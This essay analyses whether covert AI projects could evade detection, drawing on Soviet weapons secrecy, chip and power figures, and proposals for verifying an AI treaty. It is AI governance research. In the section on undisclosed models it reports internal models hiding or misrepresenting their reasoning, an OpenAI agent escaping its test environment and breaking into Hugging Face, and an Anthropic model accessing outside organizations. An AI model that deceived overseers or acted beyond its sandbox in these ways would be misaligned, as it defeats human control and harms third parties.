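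AI is closer to nuclear work in the size of its largest sites. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. Cooling equipment is therefore one of the best signs of a big data center, as cooling towers would have been at Ozersk. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 AI chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but may need an array of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so such a small building with an array of them looks odd from above.

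The sites may grow too large to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, projects that within a decade a leading training run could require a data center drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

The nuclear comparison fails once an analyst has found the site. In the 1950s, an analyst who located a plutonium plant also knew roughly what it was for, whereas from a large data center an analyst can infer only that somebody is doing a lot of computing.

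### From 100,000 chips to eight

The usual unit in these calculations is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Scher and Thiergart's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. MIRI favors an international halt to work on superhuman AI. The chip itself uses 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest presumably goes to servers, networks and cooling. Eight chips, which fit in one server, therefore draw about 10 kilowatts. By Scher and Thiergart's figures for household use, 130 megawatts would supply roughly 120,000 American homes, and 10 kilowatts would supply nine or ten.

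The table applies the same rate to other sizes. The times come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes banning any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Most of the outward signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last row extends the calculation.

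| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Under 3 hours | Substations, power lines and a very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Cooling towers or chillers too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 130 kW | 117 days | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |
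| 8 | 10 kW | About 4 years | Nothing unusual |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers with at least about 10,000 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cutoff is thin. It comes from one test, in which software for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the number of candidates grows quickly as the sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

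The H100 figures are also getting old. Scher and Thiergart report that the work chips can do per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that rate has held since 2022, the newest chips could now do the work of 100,000 H100s on about 20 megawatts, and the work of eight on less power than some electric kettles use. But a covert project might have to use older chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the total number of AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Its catalog of large data centers covered only 15 percent of the total, or about three million chips. The public record therefore identifies an owner but not a building for most AI chips, whereas analysts of the Soviet post boxes often had an address before they knew who was behind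 it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But a million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, so the practical limit on a single hidden site is far lower. Some chips have disappeared from the records through smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

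### Could a developer hide a training run?

A developer could probably hide a training run that is modest by today's standards but would have been impressive not long ago. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 H100s would need about seven weeks to match the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. The building that housed them could have cooling equipment similar to a supermarket's.

The owner of a large civilian data center would not need a hidden building, because 100,000 chips could finish the same run in about eleven hours, between ordinary jobs. Biopreparat's reserve factories were similar, but they needed special equipment and trained staff to switch to making weapons, whereas a data center operator would mainly need to load different software.

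Better training methods make a covert training run easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Combined with more efficient chips, this cuts the power needed almost fivefold each year. If both trends continue and the covert developer has access to the new methods and chips, a run that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 27 in a year and less than 6 in two.

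Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Google trained its early Gemini models across more than one data center. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could eventually divide a run of 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts. They suggest that even a 30 percent increase in cost would not deter it. Their 2024 forecast depends on further progress, since running many distant sites together is difficult.

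The risk from covert projects depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, hiding the work gets easier every year because new methods reduce the number of chips needed. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, size still matters, because an open competitor can apply the same methods to many more chips. A covert project with 5,000 chips might then copy the previous year's best model without being able to surpass the current one.

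### Hiding the research behind it

Research leaves much weaker signatures. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models on which they were based. For each innovation, he added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it, including tests of variants. About half of the innovations had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 GPUs.

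Scher calls a cluster of eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, which many university departments and small companies could afford.

Barnett's finding probably understates the computing that research requires. He counted the experiments in published papers, which would leave out failed projects that never led to a paper. Some papers gave too little information for an estimate, and for others he relied on figures from their authors. He also selected ideas that had already succeeded in large models, so his estimate leaves out the work of finding out which ideas would. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, and that some of the most important innovations bring much larger gains in large models than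 in small ones. A covert group with one server could produce promising ideas but would have trouble telling which ones would matter in large models.

Secret AI development could therefore have an almost invisible stage of small experiments and a more visible stage of large-scale testing and training. The CIA's 1985 memorandum on Soviet biological weapons described a similar division between secret institutes and civilian plants. Scher reports that published analyses disagree about how much the need for larger experiments limits AI research, and that the public evidence does not settle the question.

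### How many people would have to know?

Few people could do such work. Scher and colleagues' estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and chip company employee. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Biopreparat alone employed about 30,000 people in weapons work, though that included technicians and other staff as well as scientists.

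The small pool of AI researchers makes a covert project easier to notice in one respect. Leading researchers publish, attend conferences and know one another, so if several vanished, their colleagues might wonder why. British intelligence noticed when Riehl and Hertz left Germany in 1945. But a project that needed only a few dozen of the tens of thousands of researchers could hire less famous people. Iraq ran its biological weapons program with about 500 people.

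AI systems that do research could reduce the number further. Scher expects them to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time governments could agree to restrict that research. Developers can copy these systems at will, and they would be much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they were small enough to run on consumer hardware. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a speculative blog post, argues that a few scientists directing thousands of AI workers could keep rapid progress secret, partly because data centers running internal AI workers look much like those serving customers.

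Replacing a large staff with capable AI models would remove the weakness that did most to expose the Soviet programs. Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov could describe secret work because their employers had needed human scientists and managers to do it. A project with twenty people who know its purpose has far fewer potential defectors than one with thousands. However, the models would need chips to run on, and the developer would have to account for the extra electricity they used.

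### A secret laboratory in Shenzhen

The best recent example of Soviet-style secrecy related to AI comes from its supply chain. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

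Some of the methods resembled Biopreparat's. One engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using false names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, helped coordinate thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. It kept its own semiconductor teams apart so that they did not know what the others were doing, and many team members slept at work during the week. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed who was buying the parts.

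The Chinese government had made semiconductor self-sufficiency a public goal, and from 2019 it recruited experts from abroad with large bonuses. A group at a Shanghai institute under Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, filed eight patents on ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun that had worked on the prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. A careful reader could have inferred from these signs that a serious effort was under way, but not that the prototype already existed.

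The prototype was finished in early 2025, so it stayed out of public view for most of a year. Reuters gave no starting date for the laboratory, but if work began with the recruitment drive, the project could have stayed secret for up to six years. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be partly right, because the machine had produced ultraviolet light but no working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

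Two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters on condition of anonymity, and others confirmed parts of their account. Most of the Soviet secrets had also come out through human sources. Chinese authorities did not respond to requests for comment, so the project became public without official admission. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

Reuters reported no false civilian purpose for the laboratory, so it was not a cover organization in the Soviet sense. Its machine filled nearly an entire factory floor, which suggests that a large object inside an industrial building can stay hidden if the people around it keep quiet. A working chip industry would be much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not currently make leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to keep secret, and one prototype does not prove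 them wrong.

### Undisclosed models at known companies

A company can hide dangerous AI work from outsiders without lying about what it does. Unlike Biopreparat, Anthropic and OpenAI have no cover story, since they truthfully say that they build powerful AI. But outsiders cannot easily learn how capable their unreleased models are or what the companies use them for. Their secrecy is closer to that of the Soviet nuclear program after 1949, when the program's existence was public but its output was still secret.

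Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. She also reported that employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or to stop training new ones.

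The companies had not kept these models completely secret. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. No Soviet manager would have discussed unfinished weapons this way, and dozens of Biopreparat employees could not have talked to a journalist and gone back to work.

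Still, under voluntary disclosure, the company chooses what to reveal. An outsider who sees a mathematical proof learns that a strong model exists but not what it can do in, say, computer security. The company may not know either, whereas Soviet officials knew what their institutes were making. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

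Accidents can also expose unreleased models, much as an anthrax leak drew attention to Sverdlovsk. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies disclosed what had happened, unlike Moscow after Sverdlovsk.

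### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal testing?

The break-ins raised the question of whether a company is legally required to let European regulators examine a model it has not released. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports for The Next Web that the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act, judged the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

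The dispute is about two exemptions in the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had entered service by escaping from a test.

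*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis published before the incidents, reads the exemptions more narrowly. It argues that the Act applies when a company uses an AI system in the EU, even if nobody outside the company has access, and that Article 2(6) covers only models used solely for research. On this reading, a company that used an unreleased model in its ordinary business would lose the exemption. It might keep the exemption for a model used only for AI research, although that use could speed up the development of more powerful models.

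A Commission official took a middle position in the Euronews report, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Under this reading, regulators could act only after something had gone wrong, and they could not act against a more dangerous model that stayed inside its test environment.

By December, officials seemed to be considering a broader theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. People familiar with the matter described this theory to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts accept it, the Act would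 cover some work inside the laboratory despite the exemption. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

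## How could hidden AI work be found, and what does the Soviet record say about the proposals?

Inspectors could probably find most of the world's AI chips, but they would usually need an insider to learn what a secret group was doing with them. Freight records and photographs led Western analysts to Soviet nuclear plants, while Biopreparat's cover lasted until one of its institute directors defected. Policy researchers have listed many ways to look for covert AI projects, but most of the technical ones are not ready for use.

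*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking. Three rely on equipment (security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence agencies). In principle, any one layer could show whether a country was keeping an agreement, so the others serve as backups. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on some kinds of AI research, from code reviews to sting operations. The table sorts the main proposals by what they look for.

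| Looking for | Main proposals | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their supply | Sales records, counts at data centers, chips that report their location | How many chips a buyer has, and roughly where |
| Power and buildings | Satellite images, power meters | How large a site is and how hard its chips are working |
| Money | Records of purchases, chip rentals and hiring | Who is paying for a lot of computing |
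| Research activity | Resident auditors, reviews of code and papers | What the staff are working on |
| People | Whistleblowers, interviews, informants | What insiders say the work is for |

### Following the chips

In their report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers. Data centers may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to make many small ones work as one, whereas chips come from only a few companies. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. Governments could begin this at once if they were willing to let inspectors in.

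Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from faking the result. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia plans location checks for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, but has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China but not to identify the building it is in. Western analysts had located the German biophysicists near Kyshtym with about the same accuracy by 1951.

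The Soviet record partly supports chip tracking. Unusual orders for calcium and nickel mesh helped to expose nuclear plants, though Western analysts got the calcium shipping document through an informant. Biopreparat's fermenters attracted no such notice. AI chips fall somewhere in between, because few organizations buy them by the ten thousand, but most of those that do have an ordinary commercial reason. Sales records could therefore lead inspectors to a site without revealing its purpose.

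Chip smuggling into China is a more recent test. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and investigators, journalists and prosecutors have been looking for violations for several years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought in chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the middle estimate is right, more than half of the total left no public trace.

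Searches of trade records alone have found much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $31,000 each, that sum would buy about 430 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's middle estimate. C4ADS was looking for patterns and did not try to count every chip, but the gap shows how much a search of freight records can miss.

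### Could governments trace 98.5 percent of the chips?

The most detailed public plan for dealing with covert projects is Plan A, published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do, but it does predict the effects the plan would have.

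The plan's best-known figure is that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the reasoning. Most chips are in data centers that are hard to hide because they use the output of entire power plants. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed sites that both could audit, and put auditors in the chip factories to make sure new chips went to the same sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, put the share of AI computing in large data centers that governments could declare at about 99 percent.

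The project's analysts also estimated, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort started one year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Plan A leaves 1.5 percent untraced, just above the top of that range, so 98.5 percent looks like a cautious figure rather than a best guess.

It is cautious only if the analysts are right to assume that the American government will carry out the plan competently and that the other side has a head start of a year. A head start is realistic, since the Soviet Central Committee approved the expansion of its biological program about four months before the treaty was signed, but a government that expected a deal could begin much earlier. Plan A may also allow for too little smuggling. If Epoch AI's chip counts all use the same unit, its middle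 estimate for smuggling into China is about 3 percent of the world total, twice the plan's figure. However, some of those chips may be in large data centers that inspectors would easily find, and China has never promised to let anyone count them.

Plan A gives a secret project less than a 10 percent chance of success, because the project would have to stay hidden and still make progress fast enough to matter. In the branch of the scenario where China tries, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million, and roughly half of them are used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing for research as the secret one. Astral Codex Ten reports that even with the full 1.5 percent, a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

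The secret project would have to both stay hidden and move fast enough, so the two probabilities multiply. If each were 30 percent, the project would have a 9 percent chance of success. These percentages are only an illustration, since it is unclear how the analysts divided their own figure. In the Soviet case, Biopreparat kept its cover for about fifteen years with some 30,000 people in weapons work, longer than the decade or so that the secret AI project would need. A government planning to cheat could reasonably hope to do as well. Most of the case for odds below 10 percent must therefore rest on the project being too slow rather than on it being caught.

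The day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, wrote that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still had "substantial uncertainty". He thought further work could improve the analysis significantly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, is that China could gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow American AI. A low chance of success might therefore not deter it from cheating. The Soviet generals who accepted the Biological Weapons Convention for its propaganda value reasoned similarly. Inspections would make cheating riskier, but only if getting caught had serious consequences.

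### Power meters and photographs

Satellite images play a small part in the newer proposals. Baker and colleagues count them among the "less robust" supplements to their six layers. This fits the Soviet record, where photographs revealed the huge diffusion plants but not the centrifuges at Novouralsk.

Sensors inside a declared data center could reveal more. Inspectors would use them to measure how much electricity the chips used and estimate how much computing the chips could have done with it. The owner would hand over a list of the jobs the chips had run, and inspectors would check it by repeating a sample of those jobs on a small computer that both sides trusted. If the listed jobs accounted for all the available computing, none would be left for a secret training run.

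American analysts could not work out Soviet uranium output from the plants' electricity use, because they did not know how efficiently the plants used it. Baker and colleagues list almost the same question among the unsolved problems in AI verification: how much useful work a given set of chips can do, and how much power that should take. AI inspectors would be better placed than the CIA was, because they could test the same model of chip themselves.

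In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish how much goes into making models more capable. They argue that the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could cut the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing, a company with a million chips could still leave the work of 60,000 unexplained.

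Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler check that avoids this problem. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The owner could still serve customers but could not efficiently use the group in a large training run, and the inspectors would not need to see any code. In this respect, AI equipment may be easier to control than the Soviet program's dual-use equipment, since nobody could have altered Biopreparat's fermenters to grow vaccine strains but not anthrax.

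Most of this technology is still in development. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) profiles some of the few engineers working on it. Scher and Thiergart thought one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity, would take less than two years to design and test. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a survey, concludes that governments that agreed to stop training now would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. With better tools, they could let the data centers run again.

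### Money and paperwork

Buying or renting chips and hiring people to use them costs money, so Scher suggests that intelligence agencies look for unusual payments. Sellers already have to do some of this checking. BIS, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, gives exporters a list of warning signs in a customer's behavior and forbids them to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning what a customer intends to do.

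Public purchasing records can reveal attempts to buy restricted chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Chinese civilian universities, some with links to the defense industry, that sought them. One university wanted the chips for the remote control of a container terminal and had also supplied a ship design institute owned by a state arms manufacturer. Minzu University of China awarded a contract for a facial recognition server as part of a "smart classroom" project. C4ADS found that such chips were often part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials.

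These purchases may be what the universities say they are. A container terminal needs remote control, just as Soviet hospitals needed Biopreparat's antibiotics. An investigator can tell from the contract who bought the chips and for what stated purpose, but would have to visit the university to learn more.

Financial records did little to expose the Soviet programs, because the state owned the banks and kept its budgets secret. Foreigners could see only what it bought abroad. A private AI company would find it harder to hide its spending, because its investors, auditors and banks all keep records. A government could fund a secret project much as the Soviet government did, and foreign investigators would again have to rely on its purchases from other countries. In either case, they would learn nothing from small purchases, since hundreds of thousands of organizations can afford eight chips.

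### Watching the research itself

Scher is less optimistic than the AI Futures Project. He writes that AI research "appears more difficult to detect" than the secret weapons programs of the past, because chips and data centers are its only conspicuous physical inputs and research needs relatively few of them. Plan A considers how many chips a government could hide, while Scher is partly concerned about people who need hardly any, including academics who break a research ban because they disagree with it.

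For organizations that declare themselves, Scher suggests auditors who work on the premises, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could screen an organization's code for forbidden research and report only the violations, so that human inspectors would not have to read all of it. Several employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way, so a manager who wanted to cheat would have to recruit or deceive them.

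Biopreparat's managers would have chosen to deceive them and could easily have done so. Most of its lower-level staff could have signed such a statement in good faith. Written notes would not have helped an inspector at the anti-plague institutes either, because directors there had reworded the military's orders. Code is harder to disguise. An inspector who could run a program would find out whether it trains a large model, whatever the program is called, but would still not know what the owners meant to do with the model.

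The International Atomic Energy Agency collects published scientific papers as part of its monitoring, and Scher thinks an AI agency could do the same. The Soviet examples are discouraging because nobody could tell from Petrov's catalyst articles or the venom research alone whether they were connected to a weapons program.

Scher's view and Plan A's estimate conflict only if a small group can make a very large discovery. A secret project with a two-hundredth of its rivals' computing would need methods about 200 times as efficient to catch up. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, that is nearly five years' progress, and the whole field produced that gain using far more chips than any hidden group would have. In an online discussion of the plan, one critic told the AI Futures Project that researchers would probably find a much more efficient method anyway if they kept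 sharing ideas freely, and that governments should restrict publication. Another reader replied that about 90 percent of improvements in methods depend on large-scale computing. The project answered that limits on researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but it was open to stricter measures if governments had the will. Nobody has enough evidence to settle whether a small group could make such a discovery, and Plan A's low odds for a secret project depend heavily on the answer.

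### One defector in 450,000 person-years

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues consider such programs simple and nearly ready, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Biopreparat seems to offer a way to measure this. It had about 30,000 people in weapons work, and in 15 years one senior member defected:

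30,000 people × 15 years = 450,000 person-years for each defection

At the Soviet rate of one defector per 450,000 person-years, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would take 450 years, on average, to produce its first defector.

This figure is almost worthless, most obviously because it comes from a single event. If Pasechnik had not defected, or if someone else had defected in 1980, the answer would be very different. If defections happen at random at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected wait runs from about 120 years to almost 18,000.

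Total staff is also the wrong number to use, because most of Biopreparat's employees did not know enough to expose it, and almost none of those who did could travel abroad. The table shows how much the answer changes with other assumptions. The third row assumes that 30 people in Biopreparat and 100 in the AI project knew the purpose of the work and could leave the country. Both numbers are invented, though Smithson's "handful" of trusted travelers suggests that the first is close. The last row uses Iraq, where about 500 people worked on biological weapons and Hussein Kamal, who had directed the program, fled 12 years after it restarted.

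| Assumption | Person-years per defection | Expected wait for a 1,000-person AI project |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 Biopreparat staff count for all 15 years | 450,000 | 450 years |
| Staff numbers grew steadily from zero to 30,000 | 225,000 | 225 years |
| Only people who know the purpose and can travel count | 450 | 4.5 years |
| Iraq's rate instead of Biopreparat's | 6,000 | 6 years |

The chance of a leak also changed from year to year, so an average over the quiet years is a poor guide to what happens in a crisis. Alibek left less than three years after Pasechnik, and Mirzayanov published his article the same year Alibek left, because by then the state that had frightened them was falling apart.

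Finally, the calculation leaves out smaller leaks, such as the emigrants' reports of 1984. These did not break the cover, mainly because nobody could go and check them. If there had been a right to inspect, a vague tip from a junior employee might have been enough to expose the work.

### What has changed since Biopreparat

A scientist who wants to expose a secret AI project today has several advantages over Pasechnik. Pasechnik had to wait for a trip to Paris, whereas many AI researchers cross borders for conferences and jobs. In most countries they also work for private companies and can find another employer if they quit. A Soviet scientist who left a weapons institute still depended on the same state for a job and a home. Soviet censors also sent inspectors to check how organizations used their copying machines, but an employee can now photograph a document with a phone and send it abroad,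 unless the employer keeps phones out of the building.

Whistleblowers can also earn money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher treats this program as a model and would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) proposed that Congress authorize a whistleblower program for chip smuggling.

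Funding rewards from fines suits companies better than governments. A smuggler or an AI company can be fined enough to cover the reward, but a foreign government running a secret laboratory will not pay a fine, so somebody else would have to fund the program. Large rewards would also attract people with false stories like Curveball's, so inspectors would still have to check what informants told them.

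Other conditions have changed less. Fear still keeps people quiet. Iraqi scientists signed papers accepting execution if they talked, and a government could make the same threat to AI engineers or take away their passports. The Shenzhen laboratory's false names and separate teams suggest that compartmentation still works too. An engineer can improve a training method without knowing which model it is for, much as the pesticide workers at Omutninsk did not know why young doctors kept arriving.

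Compartmentation is a particular problem for interviews because a deceived worker will pass by answering honestly. A lie detector would show only that the worker believed the cover story. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests for their own staff, but as Scher notes, scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. Interviews are more useful with managers who know the truth and have to improvise. When the visitors to Vector asked about smallpox in January 1991, the answer was no, but they learned more from the long halt in the tour afterward.

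The biggest change could be that AI systems replace most of the staff, leaving a few dozen people whom the organizers could choose for their loyalty. Scher thinks this would help inspectors in one way, because people will object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But inspectors can monitor only the AI systems they know about, so they would again have to find the chips first.

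Scher also expects a legal ban to reduce the number of people willing to do forbidden research. He informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This seems plausible for companies and universities, which could lose investors and whose staff do not want to go to prison. It is less plausible for a government that decides to cheat, since the Biological Weapons Convention did not deter the Soviet government.

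### The costs of looking

An inspector who can tell whether a data center is training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They propose equipment that analyzes a company's data confidentially, and rules requiring several parties to approve any action against a violator.

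A government's refusal to admit inspectors does not prove guilt, because it may have other secrets to protect. Soviet defense officials told Arkady Shevchenko that inspection would reveal how advanced their weapons were. A government with a legal military data center could make much the same objection. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a ban on all nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections a year each side would allow. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

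Countries that win a right to inspect may not use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No government has ever made such a demand. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for AI research. This might make searches less political, but it would also give the host some influence over who decides. Governments can also use inspections for propaganda, as Radio Moscow's accusations against Pfizer showed in 1994.

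The smaller the project inspectors are trying to find, the more they must intrude on civilian science. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves nearly all universities alone but also excludes the eight-chip experiments that Scher considers undetectable. To look for those, inspectors would have to search ordinary laboratories, offices and perhaps homes. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that even Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time, and found this at least as frightening as superintelligence.

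Inspectors can also spread the knowledge they are supposed to help contain. In the online discussion of Plan A, one participant considered a proposal for the United States and China to station officials in each other's laboratories. If either side's researchers found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would learn of it, and each could use it in secret.

The Soviet comparison is open to objection because it rests on very few cases. Two authoritarian governments ran the biological programs, which came to light around the time of a lost war or a state's collapse. No government has signed a treaty restricting AI research, so nobody has seen how a violator would behave. The estimates of how long a 1,000-person project could stay secret range from 4.5 to 450 years and depend on when two men, Pasechnik and Kamal, decided to leave.
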